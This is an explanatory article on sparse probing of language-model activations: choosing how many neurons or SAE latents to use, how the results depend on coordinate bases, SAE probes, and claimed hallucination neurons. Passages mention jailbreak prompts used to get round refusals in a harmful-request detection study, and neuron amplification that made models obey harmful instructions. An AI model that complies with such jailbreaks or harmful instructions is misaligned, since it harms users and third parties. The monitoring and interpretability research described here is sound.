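For the concentrated feature, the other 4,095 dimensions add only noise. This noise hardly matters with 10,000 examples, but with 200 it lowers the full probe's accuracy by 24 points. For the spread feature, accuracy has no peak below $d$ dimensions, even with 200 examples, because each new dimension adds more signal than noise. So having few examples doesn't justify a sparse probe unless the feature is also concentrated enough that the later dimensions add more noise than signal.

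The accuracy of real full probes usually falls less steeply than this, because a well-chosen L2 penalty shrinks the noisy weights. Real sparse probes also have a disadvantage, because they must find the useful dimensions from the same few examples. With 200 examples, the largest chance difference among 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.5, so a shift of 3.3 is easy to find, but a shift of 0.08 is far too small to pick out.

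Plotting the curve again with more training examples can show which effect dominates on real data. If the full probe was less accurate than a sparse one and the gap now closes, the full probe was overfitting. If a sparse probe is still less accurate than the full one by the same margin, the dropped dimensions held information that the kept ones lack.

### Choosing k by a margin

The value of $k$ with the highest validation score is often a poor choice, because the curve can be nearly flat around its maximum and the exact position of the peak is then mostly luck. A better rule is to take the smallest $k$ whose score is within a stated margin $m$ of the best:

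$$k^* = \min\{k : A(k) \ge \max_{k'} A(k') - m\}$$

where $A(k)$ is the validation score. The full probe should be among the candidates, with its own tuned penalty, since otherwise the margin might compare a sparse probe only with other sparse probes.

For example, suppose that 1,000 validation examples give these accuracies:

| k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

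A margin of one point selects $k = 64$, and a margin of two points selects $k = 16$. Picking the $k$ with the highest accuracy would give $k = 256$, which is sixteen times as many dimensions as $k = 16$ for a gain of 1.1 points.

The researcher should set the margin before looking at the curve, based on how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list of dimensions. Half a point might suit a monitor that has to catch rare misbehaviour, while five points might be acceptable in a search for neurons worth studying by hand. Statisticians often use one standard error of the best score instead, which here is 0.8 points and again selects 64 dimensions.

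A margin much smaller than the noise means little. Suppose the probes with 16 and 256 dimensions disagree on 51 of the 1,000 examples, and the larger one is right on 31 of those. The larger probe is then 1.1 points more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 2.5 points. Comparing the probes example by example gives a tighter estimate than comparing their separate error bars, because the probes agree on most examples.

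*ESSI*'s threshold of 95% of the full probe's accuracy is less strict than it sounds. If the full probe is right 90% of the time on two balanced classes, a probe passes if it is right 85.5% of the time. Chance is 50%, so that probe has lost 4.5 of the 40 points that the full probe gained over guessing, or about 11%.

Whatever the rule, the winning validation score is slightly optimistic, so the accuracy to report is still the one on the test set.

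### One neuron for French, a thousand for falsehood

Gurnee and colleagues made the broadest early measurement of these curves. They probed for over 100 features in ten categories across seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using adaptive thresholding to reduce $k$ from 256 to 1. For each model, they took the F1 of the best layer and averaged it over the features in each category.

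Accuracy on some features barely improved with dimensions beyond the first few. For context features, such as whether a text is in French, is Go code or comes from the US patent office, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active on nearly all tokens in that context and few others. The probes classified the average activation over a sequence of up to 512 tokens, which made their task easier because averaging removes a lot of noise. Averaging can also hide what a neuron responds to, since a neuron for French nouns would also raise the average for a French text. The researchers therefore recorded the neurons' activations token by token, which ruled out such narrower explanations.

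A dataset of true and false factual completions was at the other extreme. The researchers had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron, but small probes did badly, and accuracy kept improving until about $k = 1{,}024$, where it reached 90% on the best layer. In the simple model above, a probe can reach the same accuracy if a feature shifts each of 1,024 neurons by 0.08 standard deviations, although a probe on any one of those neurons would be right only 52% of the time. The researchers interpret their result as the probe detecting some pattern of confusion at an unexpected completion, not a representation of truth.

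The curve may have stopped at 1,024 neurons because the mean-difference filter kept only that many per layer. The result is evidence that the feature needs many neurons, but not that 1,024 are enough to match a probe on the whole layer.

Prefixes and suffixes also had no sparse representation, though full probes detected them fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need dedicated neurons for these features, because they are properties of a single token and the token's embedding already contains them.

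On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same score, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people, but their curves were not always steeper. The curves for parts of speech and compound words barely changed with size, and some of the simplest text features were sparser in the smallest models. One proposed explanation is that a larger model can split a feature. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and all-caps shouting online. A 1-sparse probe for capital letters would then do worse on the large model, even though it represents capitals in more detail.

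The position of a plateau also depends on what the probe has to tell apart. For "social security" and 20 other compound words, the negative examples contained one of the two words without the other. Many single neurons separated the compound words from these examples almost perfectly. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from everything else in the sample almost perfectly. A curve from the narrow dataset would have been flat from $k = 1$, even though the wider task needed more than one neuron.

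The effect of adding neurons also depends on the score. Logistic loss takes into account a probe's confidence as well as whether it is right, so it can keep improving after nearly every example is on the correct side of the threshold. When Gurnee and colleagues measured logistic loss on the compound words instead of F1, adding neurons lowered it up to a certain $k$, after which the curve was flat. They speculate that this point indicates how many neurons the network uses for the feature, but the curve could also flatten because the remaining neurons duplicate those already chosen.

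### Why the curve depends on the coordinates

In all of these curves, the dimensions are individual neurons. Describing the same activations in different coordinates could produce a completely different curve, even though the information would be the same.

Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, and replace every activation vector $x$ with $Rx$. A full probe with weights $w$ on the old vectors has an exact equivalent with weights $Rw$ on the new ones, because

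$$(Rw) \cdot (Rx) = w \cdot x$$

An unpenalised full probe therefore has the same accuracy before and after rotation. So does one with an L2 penalty, since rotation does not change the sum of the squared weights. (An L1 penalty is different, because the sum of the absolute weights does change.) But if $w$ has only one non-zero weight, $Rw$ will generally have $d$ of them.

The next table gives the accuracy of the best $k$ coordinates for the concentrated feature from the first table, with unlimited training data, before and after a random rotation of all 4,096 dimensions.

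| k | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 54% |
| 16 | 95% | 63% |
| 256 | 95% | 83% |
| 1,024 | 95% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 95% | 95% |

The last row shows that the rotation destroyed no information, but accuracy now rises slowly with the number of dimensions instead of levelling off early. A slow rise can therefore mean that the network spreads a feature across many directions, or just that the researcher chose axes that don't line up with the feature.

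The privileged basis of an MLP layer is a reason to think that neurons are the right axes. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The output depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along, which is a reason to expect training to align features with the neurons. Pythia uses GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, but the same argument applies.

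This is only an argument for expecting alignment, so Gurnee and colleagues tested it. They took the compound-word data from four early layers of Pythia-1B and multiplied the activations by a random square matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. In both versions they picked the 100 coordinates with the largest difference in class means, trained a 1-sparse probe on each, and compared the F1 of the best 50, averaging over five random matrices. (Such a matrix stretches some directions as well as rotating, but a full probe without a penalty is indifferent to that too.)

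The neurons predicted the compound words better than the random mixtures did. Usually one to five neurons stood out, and a long tail of others still scored well. Probes with multiple neurons also generally had lower loss than probes with the same number of random mixtures. This is decent evidence that the neuron basis is meaningful in those layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates how well features align with neurons, because random mixtures can use correlated context to tell "social security" from "social" plus another word. But the test covers one kind of feature in one model, and other features could be less well aligned.

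The residual stream has no privileged basis, so by default we should expect a sparse probe on its dimensions to score roughly as in the rotated column above. A poor score at $k = 1$ is almost no evidence about whether the model has a dedicated direction for the feature. If the probe scores well at $k = 200$, the information is redundant enough to survive the loss of most coordinates. That may be useful for a monitor that needs little compute, but it does not show where the feature is represented.

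Some coordinates are exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues allow that quirks of the optimiser may single out certain coordinates, and Delisle and Tan study massive activations, which are enormous values in a few residual-stream dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, these values put 70% to 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction. Earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that the values can be mostly independent of the input, in which case they are little use for classifying it. A ranking by raw difference in means could still put such a dimension near the top because of its scale, so standardising matters even more for the residual stream than for neurons.

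It is useful to compare the accuracy curve for any choice of coordinates with a curve for random directions. In their sweep, Gurnee and colleagues also projected the activations onto $k$ random directions and fitted a probe on those. If the chosen dimensions are barely more accurate than the random directions, $k$ dimensions suffice more because of redundancy than because of which coordinates were chosen.

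### The case for SAE latents

A sparse autoencoder is trained to provide new, sparse coordinates. If its latents match the concepts a model uses, a feature spread across the residual stream might take up only one or two latents, and the accuracy curve would again plateau early.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels argue for probing on SAE latents in a post that preceded their larger study. They accept that a plain linear probe should do at least as well on the distribution it was trained on, since an SAE only re-expresses activations and loses some information in the process. But real conditions are rarely that favorable. Far fewer latents are active on a given token than the residual stream has dimensions, so the right combination should be easier to find from a handful of examples. And if some of the training labels are wrong, a probe with a small set of meaningful latents has little with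 which to fit the errors. It might have a latent for grammar, for example, but none for sentences the annotator mislabeled.

Their first results supported this. On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes using the 100 latents with the largest difference in means beat the best of five baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on more than 40% of datasets. The baselines had an unfair advantage in the comparisons with limited data, because the best of the five was chosen by its test score. SAE probes did best on tasks that a single latent could already do, which fits the model above, where a sparse probe gains most when the feature is concentrated.

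Counting wins can make a method look better than it is, though. According to the post, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data was scarce. Someone with 20 labelled examples does not know whether SAE probes will win or lose on their dataset.

### Does adding SAE probes to the toolbox help?

Kantamneni and colleagues built their later study around that problem. They used 113 binary classification datasets and activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and replicated the work on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are from 2024. The probes used the activations at the last token of each text. The five baseline methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten possible settings. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, from SAEs with about 16,000,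 131,000 or a million latents.

As expected, larger $k$ gave better probes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* cites the study as finding that the gains began to taper off at around 512 latents. That is far too many for a person to read through, so the probe with 16 latents is interpretable but not the most accurate.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes are useful by comparing two hypothetical practitioners. The first has a set $M$ of baseline methods, picks the one with the highest validation AUC on each dataset, and is scored by its test AUC. The second does the same with SAE probes added to $M$. If SAE probes are useful, the second practitioner should score higher on average, because they can use an SAE probe when it does best on the validation data and ignore it otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

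With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and got a slightly lower average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because validation scores are noisy. Suppose an SAE probe's true AUC is 0.01 below the best baseline's, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.01. The SAE probe will score higher on validation data 16% of the time, and in those cases the practitioner will choose the worse probe.

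They then tested conditions in which SAE probes were expected to do well. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. The second practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the average AUC did not improve meaningfully at any setting. To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable when the validation labels are also wrong, so here they compared logistic regression with a single 128-latent SAE probe, and again found no advantage for SAEs.

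Kantamneni and Engels have since added a note to their original post, calling the new results "substantially more negative". This test is more convincing than counting wins because it penalizes SAE probes when they look better than they are. It still covers only particular SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues stress that probing accuracy is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. They also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, using 16 latents on a smaller model, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

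Some of the earlier enthusiasm for SAE probes may have come from weak baselines. An Anthropic team had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones when both took the maximum of each coordinate over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this makes sense for latents but not for residual-stream dimensions, because the maximum along an arbitrary axis has no particular meaning. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes with this pooling beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

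Some evidence for small $k$ comes from CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with labels that looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, took the majority vote as the truth, and concluded that about 25% of the labels were mistaken. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was clearly more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. Accuracy on these sentences appears to peak at $k = 1$, as the argument about label noise predicts.

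But across all the sentences, the three probes had about the same accuracy, so the single latent must have lost about as much on the correctly labelled sentences as it gained on the mislabelled ones. It had learned less from the labels, including the correct ones. That helps with finding labels to recheck but not with getting the most accurate classifier.

### Sparse probes on unfamiliar data

Held-out examples normally come from the same kind of data as the training set. On a different kind of data, small probes might be more accurate than a full probe, because a full probe can rely on many weak, accidental cues that the new data lacks.

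Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a 2025 post on detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, some with jailbreak text added to get round the model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set. The probes used between 2 and 50 SAE latents, selected either by difference in means or by fitting with an L1 penalty and then refitting without it on the remaining latents. The two methods gave similar results.

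The sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar data, but on the new data they did worse than the full probe on raw activations, whose accuracy hardly dropped. The team had predicted that the sparse probes would do better there. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but a small one usually remained. Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, especially for single latents, but the sparse probes still did worse than the full probe.

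Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern on the eight shifted datasets they tested, one of which shows how a sparse probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the text into French, because the latent does not respond to the French phrase at all. When one latent stops working, a probe with only a few latents has no others that can replace it, whereas a full probe uses many partly redundant directions, some of which may still work after the change.

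Pruning latents to remove accidental cues recovered at most a small part of the AUC lost to the distribution shift, which suggests that such cues were not the main problem. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They started with eight latents, had one language model describe each of them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then kept only the most relevant latent. AUC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, recognising politicians, they write that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but they presumably mean that it fell, since they conclude that the task needs all eight latents.

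The latents did prove useful at Google DeepMind for finding faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They corrected this and several other formatting differences before running the comparison. The full probe therefore learned from data that the SAE had helped to clean, which the team notes makes the SAEs look less useful than they were.

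Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, where a latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it scored highest. Latents may still be the quickest way to find such problems, since public SAEs often come with a description of each latent.

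Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the comments on the Google DeepMind post that these failures are fairly weak evidence against SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a sparse probe on its latents to generalise much better than a full probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. He thought a fair test would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a result close to the full probe's would have been acceptable, but that a real gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept.

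Both have a point. The pruning experiment is close to the test that Marks asked for, with a language model in place of the person, but modest gains on two tasks out of three are too little to settle the dispute. The dispute hardly matters for someone choosing a probe today, because the full probe did better in both studies, whatever the explanation.

### Very few positive examples

The margin rule needs a validation set, which a researcher with only a handful of positive examples may not have. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* examines this case, motivated by rare AI misbehaviour. It tests 13 probe designs on spam detection and on a benchmark of whether a model answers honestly, with as few as one positive example. For its main results, it uses no validation set and fixes the settings in advance, including $k = 1{,}024$ for the SAE probes.

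The study's main question is whether to use all available negatives or only as many as there are positives. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam, which had 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 on honesty, which had 340. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was almost zero.

Extra negatives should help up to a point. The variance of an estimated difference in class means is proportional to $1/p + 1/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. This sum is 0.4 with five of each and about 0.2 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, which is about the same as with ten of each. Adding more negatives can't bring it below 0.2, so they help at most as much as doubling both classes would. They make the ranking of the latents and their weights more reliable, but a ranking based on five positives is still rough,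 and which latents come first may not mean much.

This may be why the study keeps so many latents. With a large $k$ and an L1 penalty, the fit does part of the selection, so the choice of ranking rule matters less. The study repeats a finding from Kantamneni and colleagues that putting latents on a common scale before ranking them improves probes with fewer than 32 latents, while for larger $k$ the raw difference in means is good enough. A researcher who wants to select a few latents from little data should therefore rescale first.

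The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to new data. On text messages instead of emails, with one to ten positives, extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model and, according to the study, success on it does not guarantee success on subtler misbehaviour.

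### When a better dictionary barely moves the curve

An SAE that reconstructs activations badly might limit the accuracy of every probe on its latents, however large $k$ is. Delisle and Tan provide some evidence on this by measuring how improving their SAEs affected sparse probes.

The massive activations described earlier dominate explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which should contain most of the information about the text. A method called bypass removes the dominant direction from the SAE's input and adds it back to the output. It reduced the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 5% in the other models.

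In every model, the average accuracy of 20-latent probes over the four text-classification tasks differed by less than one percentage point between standard and bypass SAEs. For individual combinations of model and task, accuracy with bypass ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. For sentiment and news topics, at least, the information that the standard SAEs lost apparently did not limit the accuracy of a 20-latent probe.

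Bypass had a far larger effect on which latents look important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and ranked the latents by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. In the models where massive activations had distorted this ranking, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 latents had a close match in another run without bypass, compared with 73% to 99.5% with it. Two dictionaries can therefore support almost equally accurate probes at the same $k$ but differ greatly in which latents appear to matter to the model.

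## What a small set of dimensions does and does not explain

Suppose a probe on ten neurons correctly classifies 95% of unseen texts. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents the feature in those ten neurons, but that conclusion combines four claims:

- The neurons are predictive: a probe on them classifies new examples well.
- Each neuron has a readable meaning: a person can say what activates it.
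- The neurons are the only such set: no others would do as well.
- The model uses them: changing their activations changes its output in a way that fits the feature.

A clean test score supports only the claim that the neurons are predictive. The claims that they have a clear meaning, affect the output, or are unique are separate, and one can be true when another is false. For example, two duplicate neurons may each have a clear meaning and affect the output without being unique.

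### What activates a neuron outside the probing data

A score measures only how well a neuron separates the positive and negative examples in one dataset. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this limit with a probe for politicians. If every example is a person's name, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general, which would also respond to "The Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron for people's names will score almost as well, because few random tokens are names.

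Researchers call a neuron "monosemantic" if it responds to exactly one feature and "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated ones, as the compound-word neurons did. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Reading the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal this, because in a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher would conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German if they had only that list, or "prime factors" if they had only the probing data.

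Sometimes a neuron's label is close but too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, the top tokens included various words about the sport as well as its players, so these are better described as sport neurons. The hockey player neuron was an exception and looked more like a neuron for Canada.

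High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or that it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. In Pythia-6.9B, one neuron that found all the passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there is no reason that a network's categories should.

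Good precision can also be an artefact of how the researcher sampled the negative examples. One neuron detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

The neurons for languages and programming languages are the best candidates for neurons with a single meaning. One activates on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. But even among these, many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments, and the French neuron activates on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something very rare. If it occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a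 million tokens has a 90% chance of missing it.

A neuron's output weights provide separate evidence about its meaning. Multiplying them by the matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores shows which next words the neuron makes more likely. Neurons that respond to the punctuation at the end of a sentence make most capitalised words more likely and most lowercase words less likely, as expected. The lowercase words that gain most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses after a full stop.

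### Why three neurons may succeed where one fails

When a 1-sparse probe does badly and a 3-sparse probe does well, one explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Another is composition, in which the label combines simpler features that each have their own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues give "living female soccer player" as an example of composition. Suppose a network has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players, and each outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise. If each property is independently true of half the people in the data, the soccer neuron alone detects living female soccer players with 100% recall and 25% precision, for an F1 of 0.4. Adding the three neurons' outputs and setting the threshold at 2.5 gives an F1 of 1.

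As an example of superposition, suppose three polysemantic neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to unrelated phrases that together are three times as common. No unrelated phrase activates all three neurons. One neuron again has a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of 0.4, and the same sum with the same threshold gives an F1 of 1. The accuracies at $k = 1$ and $k = 3$ are identical in the two cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we have.

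Superposition works well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at each token. When "social security" appears, the three neurons activate together, and no other phrase is present to interfere. Gurnee and colleagues say that superposition is harder for features that occur at the same time, since the network would have to tell one strongly active feature from two weaker ones.

A label can also be a union of features. Suppose the label is "athlete" and three neurons respond to soccer, basketball and baseball players, one each. If the three groups are equal in size, each neuron has perfect precision but a recall of a third, and so an F1 of 0.5. This case is easier to recognise because only one of the neurons is active for a given athlete, whereas in superposition all three are active together.

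That check cannot distinguish superposition from a case like the living female soccer player, where all three neurons are also active. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. Living people and women are recognisable parts of the soccer player label, but "prime factors" is not part of "International Coven". Even polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a network with fewer features than neurons would also look polysemantic if its features did not line up with the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also argue that there are far more phrases and names to recognise than neurons, and that the neuron basis was meaningful in their test with random mixtures.

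### Are the selected neurons the only ones?

The most prominent recent claim about a small set of neurons concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether its answer is a hallucination. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$ they computed

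$$\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where $h_t$ is the output of the MLP layer and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part of it that comes from neuron $j$. They averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer and, separately, over the remaining tokens. An L1-penalised probe then learned to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else.

This pipeline selects the neurons with non-zero L1 weights, so it has no separate step for choosing the top $k$. Gao and colleagues call the ones with positive weights H-Neurons, and activity in these neurons predicts a hallucination.

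In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons are H-Neurons. A probe on them was 76.9% accurate on new trivia questions, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The advantage was similar in the other five models. It also held on biomedical questions and mostly held on questions about things that don't exist, though on the latter the Llama-3.1-8B probe was 43.1% accurate with H-Neurons and 50.6% with random neurons.

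Outperforming random neurons is good evidence that the selected neurons are predictive. It is only weak evidence that they are unique, because thousands of other sets could be equally good even if most sets are worse.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested uniqueness more directly. They repeated the selection on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it, using three question-answering datasets and somewhat different labels. Detection worked again, with an AUC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 0.628 on NQ-Open (web search questions). Their claim to have exceeded the original results is doubtful because it compares differences in AUC with differences in accuracy.

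They then ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma-3-4B. They looked for unselected neurons whose activity correlated strongly with that of a selected neuron. They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the training examples. Finally, they fitted a probe with an L2 penalty, took as many of its top neurons as there were in the L1 selection, and counted how many neurons the two sets shared.

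| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between bootstrap selections (Jaccard) | Also in the L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The Jaccard score is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two selections of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. So on TriviaQA, selecting again on a new sample of the same data changes three or four of the ten neurons.

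Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner. L1 and L2 treat near-duplicates differently, so we would expect the low overlap with the L2 list. However, a correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only about half of the other's variance ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so a partner may not be a good substitute. Cavus and colleagues did not swap in the partners and refit the probe, which would have settled whether the partners are good substitutes.

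The neurons selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, but the NQ-Open probe scored an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ without retraining. At least two separate sets of neurons can therefore detect wrong answers to biomedical questions, although the probe trained on BioASQ did better. The transferred probe ranked the answers well, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was only 54%, so it would need a new threshold.

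The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, one of which was also selected for the medical model on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues report tiny p-values for these overlaps, but they compare them with random draws from 348,160 neurons, so even one shared neuron would be significant. The p-values therefore show only that the selection isn't random, which was already clear from the detection scores.

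In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found even less agreement across subjects. In five models, they selected neurons separately for six kinds of task, including legal questions, financial sentiment and moral judgements. The average AUC was 0.783 on the task a probe was trained for and 0.563 on the others. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, which probably explains why their probes transferred better. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even in sentiment classification, so their six labels may have had little in common.

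Vaddi and Vaddi also retrained each probe with five random seeds, and the selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. They cite this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat almost the same number as a warning. Both readings are fair. Random selections would almost never overlap, so a score near 0.47 means that the signal is real. But about a third of the list changes when the procedure is repeated, so it should not be presented as the location of hallucination in the model.

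*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) suggests that the problem would remain if researchers selected neurons by their effect on the output instead of their predictive value. Yavuz gave three small language models questions that require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. He then copied the activations of 12 influential neurons from a question whose answer is "France". This made the model rank "France" above "Paris". The method worked in 28 of 32 such cases, whereas copying 12 random neurons never worked.

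Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. The full set was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer on their own. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but he chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results.

When the dimensions are SAE latents, the selection also depends on which SAE the researcher trained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. With 64 latents active at a time, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds, compared with 56% at 128 active latents and almost none at 256. A latent that exists in only one SAE can still be predictive, but a researcher who trains a new SAE will not find it.

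### Does the model use them?

Researchers test whether a model uses a neuron by changing the neuron's activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed their French neuron at zero in the smallest Pythia model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while other text was almost unaffected. This result is convincing because the damage fits the neuron's apparent meaning. But in the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be an excellent detector even if the model hardly depends on it.

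Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, drop correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

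The pattern across four tests is suggestive, but the researchers describe no control in which they scale random neurons the same way. Tripling the activations of any neurons might disturb a model enough to weaken its refusals. The researchers acknowledge that strong amplification may push a model into unfamiliar states, and suggest this is why compliance sometimes fell as the scaling factor rose. They also chose the L1 penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so the selection was not based on prediction alone.

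Cavus and colleagues included random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly, with 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma-4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

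Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 points on BioASQ. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues interpret them as confirming that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons.

The figures for random neurons make this much less convincing. On TriviaQA, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of the selected ones. The difference is one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, intervening on random neurons *raised* accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from the selected neurons. The gap between selected and random neurons is larger there (2.7 points), but the result also shows how much accuracy can change when neurons are chosen arbitrarily. The significance tests compare suppression with no change, so they don't show that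 the selected neurons differ from random ones.

Switching these neurons off also made the model slightly less accurate, when it should have become more accurate if they caused hallucinations. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy too. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept all neurons with non-zero weights, so their sets may include some whose activity predicts correct answers. Another is that any disturbance slightly damages the model. The researchers did not test the model's other abilities, and they name this as the most important gap to fill. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model uses these neurons to produce hallucinations.

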